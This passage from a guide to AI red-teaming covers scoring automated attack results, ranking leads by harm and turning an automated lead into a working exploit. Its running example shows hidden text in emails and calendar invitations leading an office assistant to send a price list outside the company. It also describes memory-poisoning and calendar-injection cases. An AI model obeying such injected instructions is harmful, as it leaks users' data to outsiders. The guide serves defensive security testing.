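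Two misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 2 misses to about 45, so the scorer might catch as few as two thirds of the real successes. With a smaller sample, the testers might conclude that the scorer misses nothing. If there were ten misses among 1,872 attempts, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 58% of the time.

A team that scans often can also label a separate set of attempts and use it to correct later counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the correction:

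true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the scorer flags, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of failures that it does not flag, here 0.98. The scorer flagged 128 of 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.064. The formula gives a corrected success rate of 0.044 ÷ 0.88 = 0.05, or 100 real successes. By the same formula, this scorer overcounts successes when fewer than about 17% of attempts really succeed and undercounts them when more do.

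The corrected number is less exact than it looks. Suppose the labelled set has 50 real successes, of which the scorer caught 45, and 200 failures, of which it wrongly flagged 4. The 95% interval Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 38 to 147 real successes. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-flag rate, because a small error in that rate affects 1,900 attempts. Labelling more failures would therefore narrow the interval more than labelling more successes.

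*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small, and biased when that set differs from the responses under test. Labels from a chatbot scan in March are therefore a poor basis for correcting a scan of hostile emails in June. The correction also gives only a total and can't identify which of the 128 flags are real, so the testers still have to read them.

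### What repeated tries show

An attack that rarely works will usually work eventually. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

probability of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100 tries. If a tool tries each attack 100 times and records only whether it ever worked, this attack will look much like one that works every time. The tester needs to know both how many times the attack succeeded and how many times it was tried.

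Nguyen and colleagues show how much repetition can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, neither keyword matching nor the rating model counted any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, at the default randomness setting of the software they used, keyword matching counted a success for all 50 requests and the rating model for 25.

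Some of those 25 may be mistakes, because scoring errors also accumulate over repeated tries. If an attack never works but the scorer wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes, 100 independent tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one false flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the reported success of Best-of-N, an attack that sends many random variants of a request and keeps the best result, came from false flags. Successes that a tool found only after many tries therefore deserve a closer reading than those it found on the first.

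The formula also gives an upper bound on the success rate when no try succeeds. If 100 independent tries produce no success, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 3%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives approximately the same result. If the scorer catches only 90% of real successes, the bound rises to about 3.3%. Ruling out a success rate as low as 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 tries with no recorded success, and more if the scorer misses some successes.

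Gautam and colleagues measured a 29% replay rate on GPT-5.4. An attack with that rate has an 18% chance of failing five retries in a row and a 3% chance of failing ten. Testers can therefore reasonably set a result aside after ten failed retries, but not after five.

All of this depends on the tries being independent, and often they aren't. If the target always gives the same response to the same input, 100 identical tries amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. The result should be close to 1, and was between 0.97 and 1.00 in that paper's main experiments. Tries also aren't independent when an attacking model learns from each refusal, which makes later tries more likely to succeed, or when the target locks the account after several suspicious messages.

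Some requests are much easier to attack than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the success rate vary between requests, following a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1). For example, one assistant might follow any hostile email 2% of the time, while another always follows one kind of email in fifty and never follows the rest. Attacks on both succeed 2% of the time on average, and a tester who sends 100 different emails once each has an 87% chance of at least one success against either assistant. If the tester instead picks one email at random and sends it 100 times, the chance is still 87% against the first assistant but only 2% against the second. A tester should therefore vary the attacks as well as repeat them.

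### Grouping by technique

After removing the false positives, the testers still have 90 successes, many of them probably duplicates. When a vendor boasts of testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests asking how many of them were the same attack.

Comparing text, the obvious way to find copies, can separate attacks that work the same way. Two hostile emails may share hardly any words because one asks for a bank transfer and the other for a price list, though both work by making the assistant treat its original task as finished. Much of the text is names, addresses and account numbers, which don't affect how the attack works. Comparing text can also group attacks that work differently if they ask for the same file.

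To group successful attacks by technique, a tester writes one sentence about how each attack changed the assistant's behaviour, leaving out the names and the file it targeted. She then groups the attacks whose sentences match. A language model can write the first draft, and the tester can check the doubtful cases. Some attacks combine two techniques and need two labels. She should also note the entry point and what the assistant did, because the same technique may need one repair in the chat window and another in the inbox. "Prompt injection" is too broad to be a useful group because it could cover all 90. A reasonable test is whether a single change to the system would probably stop every attack in the group.

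### PIPETTE and the larger pile of attacks

A large number of successful attacks can come from a small number of techniques. The best recent evidence for this is in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Developers often run an automated attacker against an agent, save every attack that works, and retrain the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* examines whether the agent ends up safer when the attacker collects more successes.

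The researchers compared PISmith, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, with a similar one called RL-Hammer on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen, including two searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. The most successful attack against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

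The researchers suspect that PISmith reused a few techniques on more and more tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

PIPETTE's own attacker therefore gets an extra reward for new techniques. The reward depends on a dictionary of techniques, which the system builds as follows:

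1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, without the details of the task.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar lists.
3. The system looks for 32 components that it can combine to rebuild all the lists, using only a few components for each.
4. A language model turns each component back into a named technique with a definition, and the system merges near-duplicates.

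The third step minimises this quantity:

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the lists, D contains the components, and Γ contains the weights that combine them. The first term measures how badly the combined components reproduce the lists. The second term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and α controls how strong this effect is.

When the attacker produces a new injection, a grading model sees the closest techniques in the dictionary and rates how fully they explain it. The system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, and the extra reward is:

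novelty reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't, so strange but useless text gets no reward. A reworded copy of a known attack scores close to 1 for "explained" and gets almost no extra reward. An attack that combines two known techniques also gets little, because the dictionary can explain it using both. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old techniques, so the attacker can't return to an earlier trick for a fresh reward.

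The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second method of retraining, in which the agent copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful attack hijacked the retrained agent:

| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
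| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the difference of 19 to 11 is large. The others come down to one or two tasks. Even with two independent sets of 40 tasks, chance would produce a gap at least as big as 19 to 11 about one time in ten. The 40 tasks also have only 17 attacker goals between them, and the ten set in a simulated Slack workspace all have the same one. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots, not typical use.

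The case for PIPETTE's attacker is stronger, since its collection gave the best result all four times. Its collection was also the largest for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied enough. But the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them, so there is some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the novelty reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the grading model against human labels or shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the poor results.

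The complete system also changes the agent's defensive training, teaching it to look for instructions in the data it has just read and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. An agent can easily resist injections by giving up whenever something looks suspicious, but the hardened Qwen3-4B did not gain its resistance this way. It completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before. On the three models tested with the search attacks, those attacks hijacked the hardened agents on at most 4 of the 40 tasks.

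It is a reasonable guess that grouping results by technique leads testers to more serious weaknesses, but PIPETTE didn't test this. It measured only how well models learned from attacks, and didn't compare testers given a raw list with testers given the same results grouped by technique. Repetition also affects testers and models differently. A model trained on 7,000 copies of one attack may stay vulnerable to others, while a tester who recognises the copies can stop reading them. PIPETTE is decent evidence that counting successes is a bad way to judge an automated attacker and that comparing text is a bad way to measure variety.

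### From 90 successes to three leads

The testers now group the 90 real successes from the scan of the office assistant. The tool also recorded which technique it used in each of the 2,000 attempts, so they can count the tries as well:

| Lead | Technique | What the assistant did | Confirmed successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | An employee presents the request as role play in the chat window | Recited its confidential instructions | 70 | 1,400 |
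| Payroll file | An employee falsely claims to work in human resources | Quoted the payroll file | 17 | 540 |
| Price list | Hidden text in an email poses as an unfinished part of the employee's task | Sent the price list to an outside address | 3 | 60 |

The role-play lead has 70 successes mainly because the tool tried it so often. It worked on 5% of attempts, as did the price-list attack. The price-list rate is much less certain because it comes from only three successes in 60 tries. Even if those tries were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The number of successes in a group is therefore a poor guide to which lead the testers should pursue first.

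The scorer's ten misses could also matter, depending on which group they belong to. Seven or eight more role-play successes would make little difference to a group of 70. But if the scorer sometimes missed an outgoing email because the assistant's written reply looked normal, all ten could belong to the price-list lead, and that attack would have worked 13 times in 60. The testers can check by reading the other 57 price-list attempts, which takes less than two hours at two minutes each.

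## Choosing which attack paths testers pursue

The two testers have three leads and must decide where to begin. Ranking the leads by number of successes would put the developer's instructions first, and ranking them by success rate per attempt would tie the instructions with the price list. Neither ranking accounts for what the company would lose. The instructions are probably of little value to an outsider, but a competitor with the price list could undercut every bid.

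### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers start with the harms a system could cause in the real world, then work back to how an attacker could cause them. They think this is more likely to produce useful results than starting from a list of attacks. They admit the harms are often hard to predict, and suggest asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

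Suppose the testers start with the possibility that a competitor gets the company's prices. The assistant could email the prices, or perhaps put them in a link that sends them to an outsider's server when the employee clicks it. An outsider could influence the assistant through an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. Together, these give the testers six paths to consider before they write any attacks. The overnight scan tried only one of these paths, in 60 of its 2,000 attempts. In 1,400 others, it tried to get the assistant to recite its instructions.

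Testers who know what a system can do also know which attacks to skip. Larger models can often read Base64 or ASCII art, while smaller ones may not. An attacker gains nothing by encoding an instruction the model can't decode, so Bullwinkel and colleagues call the smaller model "capability constrained" and consider such tests a likely waste of resources. Likewise, testers may not need to check whether a small model will explain biological weapons if it knows little about them. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

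This is good advice as long as somebody first checks that the model lacks the ability. For Base64, a tester can ask the model to decode a few harmless sentences. She has to repeat the check when the company replaces the model. To learn which tools an assistant can use, she should read its configuration, because the assistant may list them incorrectly.

*Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by IBM researchers, argues that a high attack success rate can misrepresent the risk. If a model answers a request for malware with nonsensical code, for example, a researcher may count a jailbreak although the code threatens nobody. The paper considers the likelihood of meeting an attack in real use a better guide, and advises practitioners to put likely and severe attacks first. It also notes that real attackers tend to prefer simple, cheap methods. An elaborate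 attack with a high success rate may therefore matter less than a crude one with a low rate. Starting from the highest success rate does have some advantages, because the number is already on the dashboard, it requires no guess about harm, and a lead with a high rate is usually easy to reproduce.

A low success rate is also little reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. At 5% per email, fifty independent hostile emails have a 92% chance of at least one success. The rate matters more when each failure sets the attacker back, for example because an employee notices the strange emails and reports them.

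### A ranking rule with invented numbers

The testers could combine harm with the effort each lead requires. This simple rule is only an illustration:

priority = chance of completing the path × harm ÷ hours needed

The chance is the testers' estimate that they can turn the lead into a demonstrated attack on the real system. This can differ a lot from the attack success rate. The scan ran against a test copy of the assistant, so the testers don't yet know whether the company's mail filter would stop the hostile email. Harm is on a scale where 10 means ten times as bad as 1. With invented values, the three leads look like this:

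| Lead | Confirmed successes | Chance | Harm | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 70 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.225 |
| Payroll file | 17 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Price list | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |

This order is the reverse of the order by raw counts. Dividing by the hours also affects the ranking, because without it the payroll file would come slightly ahead of the price list, by 3.2 to 3.0.

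The result depends heavily on guesses. If the chance of success for the price list is 0.15 instead of 0.3, its priority falls to 0.25 and the payroll file ranks first. With so little evidence, the testers would struggle to defend either number. It is easier for them to agree on whether they would expect to succeed at least one time in five, because the price list stays first if its chance is above about 0.19.

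The harm scores need the same review, preferably by someone who knows the business. If the developer's instructions contain a password, or the names of internal functions like those that helped Microsoft's testers steal user data, their harm score could easily be 3 instead of 1. That would raise their priority to 0.675 and put them first. The tool has already recorded the recited text, so the testers should read it before ranking anything.

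Testers can also settle a doubtful probability with a quick check, which is a better use of an hour than debating the estimate. The payroll lead depends on whether the document search ignores file permissions. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide from an OWASP project, advises testing this by querying the search index with different users' credentials, without involving the model. If an ordinary account can retrieve the payroll file, the testers might raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, which gives the lead a priority of 0.72. If it can't, they can probably drop the lead.

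The three leads need about 20 hours, and the testers have more than 60 left after reading the scan results, so they can examine all three and need the rule only to set the order. With thirty leads, they would also need it to choose which ones to skip. Because the rule values each lead separately, it would undervalue a minor weakness that makes a serious attack possible. The testers should look for such combinations before discarding the lowest-ranked leads.

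### Taking harm scores from published schemes

Taking the harm score from one of security teams' existing schemes for rating flaws would be convenient. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for flaws in its AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something, such as click a link. Extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) does not count as a vulnerability.

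This classification, like the ranking rule, puts the lead with 70 successes last. The price list is harder to classify. If the assistant summarises the morning's post automatically, the attack requires nothing from the employee and looks Critical. If she has to ask for the summary, it might be only Important, though asking is routine and she has no reason to be suspicious. Microsoft gives no severity rating for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and decides only whether a case is in scope for investigation.

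The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard for software flaws, scores each flaw from 0 to 10. These scores can miss differences that matter for AI systems. In an example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, an insider attack gets the same score whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on a third party's.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested CVSS and three other schemes on 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning. The scores barely varied. Under one scheme, DREAD, all eight prompt injections got 7 or 8 out of 10 for damage. The researchers conclude that the schemes, especially those with rigid categories,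 are poorly suited to attacks on language models.

The uniform scores may be partly due to the language models that assigned them, although those models rated a few ordinary software flaws close to the official scores. The attacks also came from research papers rather than tests of a particular company's system, and a scorer who doesn't know what the attacked model can access will probably settle on something like 7 or 8. The study shows that these schemes are poor at ranking attacks without the context of a specific system, but not how well they would rank three leads on one office assistant.

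OWASP has a scheme called AIVSS that tries to account for what an agent can do. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The assessor starts with a CVSS score and rates the agent on ten factors, such as whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

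uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, a hostile message passes through a customer-service agent and crashes the agents behind it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, the factors add up to 8, and there are no defences in place. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, which raises the score to 9.4 and the severity rating from High to Critical.

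AIVSS covers the right factors, but it tends to push the scores for a capable agent towards 10. In three of OWASP's worked examples, it raises scores of 9.4, 8.7 and 7.1 to 9.9, 9.7 and 9.4. All three final scores are Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the scores would not help a team with these three flaws decide where to start. The formula also lowers a score by at most a third for good defences. Requiring an employee to approve every outside email might prevent nearly all leaks of the price list, but the score would fall far less than the risk. OWASP describes this limit, a multiplier of 0.67, as provisional.

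The ranking rule multiplies harm by probability, so it needs a scale on which a harm of 10 is ten times as bad as a harm of 1. AIVSS scores aren't on such a scale, so the testers can't use them directly as the harm. OWASP warns that the distance between 5 and 6 does not mean the same as the distance between 9 and 10, and that averaging scores is meaningless. To check their own harm scores, the testers can ask the company whether it would rather suffer ten leaks of the assistant's instructions, each scored 1, or one leak of the price list, scored 10. If the company has no clear preference, the scores are about right.

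Published schemes are still a useful source of questions. OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much an agent can do on its own, whether the effects last into later sessions, whether they can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo them. For example, the company can correct a mistaken calendar entry but can't take back a price list that a competitor has received.

### Giving uncertain leads more automated trials

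The success rate of the price-list attack is still very uncertain. Automated attempts cost less than testers' time, so the tool can run a few hundred more overnight. Dividing them equally between the price list and the developer's instructions would be wasteful, since the testers already know the success rate for the instructions fairly well.

Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, gives more trials to options that look promising or are still uncertain. For each lead, the tool describes its current knowledge of the success rate with a Beta distribution. With no evidence at all, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The price list has 3 successes and 57 failures, so its distribution is Beta(4, 58), which is wide. The developer's instructions have Beta(71, 1,331), which is narrow.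 The tool then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random success rate from each lead's distribution.
2. Multiply each rate by the harm score for that lead.
3. Run one more attempt on the lead with the highest result.
4. Score the attempt, update that lead's distribution and return to step 1.

At first, the price list would get about nine in ten attempts and the payroll file most of the rest. If only two of the next 200 price-list attempts succeeded, the price list's distribution would become Beta(6, 256), with an average of about 2%. The payroll file would then get more than half of the attempts. Step 2 is an addition to the standard method. Without it, the tool would favor the attack with the highest success rate, however harmless.

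If the price list gets 600 more attempts and 5% still succeed, the plausible range for its success rate would narrow from 1–14% to about 3.5–7%. The scorer would flag roughly 40 of the new attempts, including about a dozen false positives. The testers should read all the flagged attempts, which would take an hour and a half, because scoring mistakes would otherwise affect where later attempts go. The new attempts should also vary in wording.

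Another 10,000 trials on the test copy would show how often it obeys a hostile email, but not whether the company's mail filter would let the email through. The testers estimated a 0.3 chance of completing the path partly because of that filter.

A low success rate, even a precisely measured one, isn't a reason to drop a serious lead. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact result just because it seldom occurred in testing, and recommends assuming that attackers already know the attack. For indirect prompt injection, the likelihood then depends on whether an attacker can get hostile text into the data the system reads without anyone noticing. For example, anyone with an employee's email address can send them a message containing such text.

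### What never reaches the ranking

The ranking rule covers only attacks that someone has tried and a scorer has flagged. An untested path has no successes, so it gets no priority, however dangerous it may be.

A coverage map makes such gaps visible. It is a table with the ways into the system down one side and the harmful results along the top, and each cell gives the number of successes and attempts. This is the map for the office assistant:

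| Entry point | Recites its instructions | Reveals a restricted file | Sends company data outside | Gives a misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | 70 of 1,400 | 17 of 540 | Not tested | No scorer |
| Email | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 60 | No scorer |
| Calendar invitation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No scorer |
| Shared document | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No scorer |

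The scan made 2,000 attempts but covered only three of the sixteen cells. Some of the gaps matter little, since few people would hide text in a calendar invitation to make the assistant recite its instructions. But hidden text in an invitation could also make the assistant send company data outside the company, which is worth testing because the same kind of text has already worked in an email. The tool could run 100 attempts overnight. If none succeeded and the attempts were varied enough, the testers could report that the success rate is probably below about 3%.

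OWASP AI Exchange recommends deciding before the test which parts of a system to cover, how deeply and with how many attacks, and then explicitly reporting the untested threats, because "coverage gaps are findings". The client needs to know about these gaps, even though penetration testers wouldn't normally call them findings. Otherwise, if the final report doesn't mention calendar attacks, a manager may assume that calendars were tested and found safe.

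Running an automated tool for longer may not fill the gaps in its coverage. Search methods such as TAP tend to repeat themselves, and Rawat and colleagues point out that this leaves other possible attacks unexplored. Some newer methods ensure variety by working through a grid of attack styles and types of harm, but they can't reach a style or harm outside it. Coverage also depends on the choice of tool. For example, OWASP AI Exchange's list of testing tools marks direct prompt injection as covered by Armory but leaves indirect prompt injection blank. A team that relied on Armory alone could run it for a month without testing the price-list attack.

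Even a filled cell may have been tested less thoroughly than it appears. OWASP AI Exchange warns that an agent which resists a single hostile message may still fail over a long conversation. If the map distinguished single messages from long conversations and covered five languages, its sixteen cells would become 160. Rawat and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every attack and every type of harm, so testers also have to choose among the gaps, again by asking which could hide the most harm.

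The last column of the map poses a different problem, because automated scorers can miss the harm. Suppose a supplier's email makes the assistant leave an unfavourable clause out of its summary of a contract. The summary reads well and no data leaves the company, so a scorer that looks for leaks will pass it. Somebody who knows the contract has to spot the omission. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that model-based scorers work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has relied on human experts.

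Sometimes a team can write the missing criteria. Microsoft's red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for evaluating chatbots that talk to people in distress. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms by severity. Writing them takes much longer than setting up another scan, and until they exist, people have to read the conversations.

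Because they are short of time, testers may also stop looking where the tool found nothing. A result of zero successful attacks could mean that the system is well defended, but it could also mean that the attacks were weak, the scorer missed the successes, or the agent running the tests refused to carry them out. Before trusting a zero on a serious harm, a tester should check the number of attempts, read a few of them, and try one or two attacks of her own.

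### Testers' skill and agency

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation can also undermine testers' skill and their power to make real decisions about the work. If a company automates mainly to produce more attacks for less money, it will treat its testers' time as a cost to reduce. The testers then have fewer chances to build expertise and are less able to oversee the tools.

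Zhang and colleagues base this on content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Platforms automated some of it to save money and handle more posts. The pressure for speed, they say, may have led to harsher treatment of moderators, who had to keep up without extra support. Many left, and some sued. Automated systems could also add to the workload by wrongly flagging harmless posts, which people then had to review. Testers might face similar pressure if they have to check hundreds of reported automated successes by a deadline.

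There is a case for giving routine work to automated tools. Testers learn little from typing the 1,400th role-play prompt, and they could spend the hours saved on the price list. The work can also be distressing when it involves abuse or self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team added automation to its manual testing because it had too many products to test by hand. They still want people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

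Zhang and colleagues would accept much of this. They propose a hybrid approach, in which tools produce variations on expert-written prompts, help train newcomers, and perhaps make disturbing images less realistic so that assessing them is less distressing. The remaining dispute is over whether routine work also teaches testers something. The first hundred prompts probably do, because a beginner learns from them how a model refuses and what gets it to comply, though the 1,400th may not. If the tool writes all the prompts, a team with excellent senior testers today may have nobody to replace them in five years.

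There is little evidence that testers lose skill. Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy with moderators and offer no experiment with red teamers. The analogy is imperfect because moderators must handle whatever users post, while testers usually have some choice about what to attack. The concern seems reasonable for junior staff but weaker for experienced testers who understand the tool and can overrule it.

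The effect on testers' skills probably depends largely on what the tool leaves for them to do. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that proposes test cases to developers writing instructions for a language model. The developer marks the bad responses and briefly explains what is wrong with them. The 16 study participants wrote more detailed instructions, built larger test sets and were more satisfied when using this tool than when using a simpler system. They weren't red teamers, and the study didn't measure whether they learned or lost any skill. But a testing team could easily borrow the idea by asking testers to write down why an attack worked before they see the tool's explanation.

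### Reserving time for unguided work

A team can address both the coverage gaps and the loss of practice by reserving some hours for testers to explore without regard to the tool's ranking. A tester could use this time before seeing the scan results, so that they don't influence where she looks. She might spend a morning using the assistant as an ordinary employee would, and notice that it treats a colleague's calendar note as an instruction. The team should record on the coverage map what she tried, including failed attempts, or the next tester may repeat her work.

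Zhang and colleagues want to keep room for human-driven testing, but neither they nor Bullwinkel and colleagues say what share of the time it should get. A team that reserves a fifth of its time, here 16 of the testers' 80 hours, is relying on its own judgement. A larger share makes sense when a system is of a new kind, because nobody has yet written probes for its particular weaknesses, or when much of the coverage map is empty. Much of the office assistant's map is empty, and its testers will also have about 40 hours to spare after following the three leads. In later tests, the team can compare what the guided and unguided hours produced and adjust the share. Serious weaknesses are rare, though, so a few weeks of unguided work without a result would prove little.

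## From an automated lead to a working exploit

The coverage map for the office assistant showed that nobody had tried hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. To cover part of that gap, the two testers ran 100 automated attempts, and in four of them the assistant emailed part of the price list to an outside address. They pursued this lead first because the attack does the same harm as the hostile email and the mail filter doesn't stop it. Invitations from strangers appear in employees' calendars even when the filter quarantines the email that carried them.

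Four successes on a test copy don't tell the company much. It needs a working exploit, meaning an attack that a tester can carry out from start to finish and tie to a concrete harm. The handover from tool to tester, and back again, has seven steps:

1. Reproduce the result.
2. Remove everything the attack doesn't need.
3. Form a hypothesis about why it works, and test it.
4. Find out what data and actions it can reach.
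5. Look for other weaknesses that would extend it.
6. Prove the harm with dummy data.
7. Return the attack to the tool, to measure how often it works and on which variants.

### Reproducing the result and tracing its source

One of the testers opens the tool's record of the clearest success. She sets up a fresh employee account with the same model, instructions, connected tools and permissions, and replays the attack ten times. It works twice. She then replaces the hostile invitation with an ordinary one from the same outsider and repeats the employee's request ten times, to check whether the assistant sometimes emails the price list to outside guests even without the hidden instructions.

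She also has to check where the assistant read the instructions. Because the invitation arrived by email, the same text is in both the inbox and the calendar. If the assistant read it in the inbox, the mail filter would probably stop the attack on the live system. She deletes the email, leaves the calendar entry in place and asks the assistant again, and the attack still works.

This kind of check becomes slow when there are a dozen data sources. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates it for an agent whose data may already contain hidden instructions. It looks for the source that holds the instructions and the tool through which the agent read them, which together the paper calls the ingestion path. PI-Hunter lists the agent's tools and sources, then writes ordinary user requests that each target one source, such as a request to go through recent unread emails. A model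 reads the full record of what the agent did and looks for signs that the retrieved text changed the agent's behaviour. PI-Hunter then rewrites the requests, for example by widening a date range so that the agent reads more. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that instruction or source so that the search doesn't keep finding the same one.

The researchers compared PI-Hunter with a simpler method, in which a model chats freely with the agent. This table gives the share of poisoned sources that each method found in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, under the strongest attack they used:

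| Model behind the agent | Free chat | PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 48% |

Between 77% and 80% of the sources that PI-Hunter flagged were poisoned, so a tester could start with its list. But the improvement is large for only one of the four models, and PI-Hunter missed about half of the poisoned sources with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the data are clean. He, Miculicich and colleagues say they haven't tested PI-Hunter in live systems.

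Testers can temporarily block a known attack path without the software, then look for another. In this case, the tester disconnects the calendar and puts the same instructions in a shared document. The assistant sends the price list in one of twenty tries, so the company has a second path to close.

### Stripping the attack down

The tool's invitation gives the sender an impressive job title, stresses urgency, includes encoded text, presents its request as preparation for the meeting, and supplies an outside address. The tester removes one element at a time and reruns what is left. The company can then see what it has to defend against, and others can reproduce the attack more easily.

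Because the attack works only about 20% of the time, a few failures after deleting an element are weak evidence that the attack needed it. Even if the deletion had no effect, it would take 14 tries for the chance of failing every time to drop below 5%. The tester should decide which element to remove and let the tool run the repeated tries.

Removing elements one at a time can also mislead. Rawat and colleagues warn that the elements behind a successful attack are hard to identify and may matter in combination. Suppose either the job title or the urgent tone alone is enough to make the request seem legitimate. Deleting just one would make no difference, and the tester might conclude that neither matters. She therefore also deletes both together. In this case, the attack still works without the title, the urgency or the encoded text, and needs only the outside address and the request presented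 as meeting preparation.

### Testing an explanation

The tester now suspects that when an employee asks for help preparing for a meeting, the assistant looks up related documents and treats the request in the invitation as part of that task. If the tester is right, the attack should work when the employee asks for a briefing, but rarely when the employee asks only what time the meeting starts. In ten tries of each, it works four times with the briefing and never with the question about the start time. That is weak evidence, but the log also supports her hypothesis, since the assistant searched for documents only when it was preparing a briefing.

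Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, describes a real test of this kind on an email assistant that could save notes and consult them later. The testers sent it an email that made it save a false rule to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outsider. They then sent ten ordinary emails about the code, and the attack succeeded on four. On the other six, the assistant answered without consulting its notes. The testers then changed the developer's instructions to encourage the assistant to check its notes. It did so before every reply, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

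Ten emails are too few to measure either rate well, but the record of when the assistant consulted its notes supports the explanation. The testers measured the 80% rate on an assistant they had altered, so it would be wrong to report it as the original assistant's risk. The result is still useful to developers, who might easily add the same instruction to get better answers and thereby make the attack about twice as successful.

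### What the attack can reach

The office assistant acts with the permissions of the employee using it, so a malicious invitation sent to a sales director exposes more than one sent to a receptionist. The tester repeats the attack with a test account for each role and checks what else the assistant can do. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the invited user asked Google's Gemini to read out the week's events, it deleted one of them.

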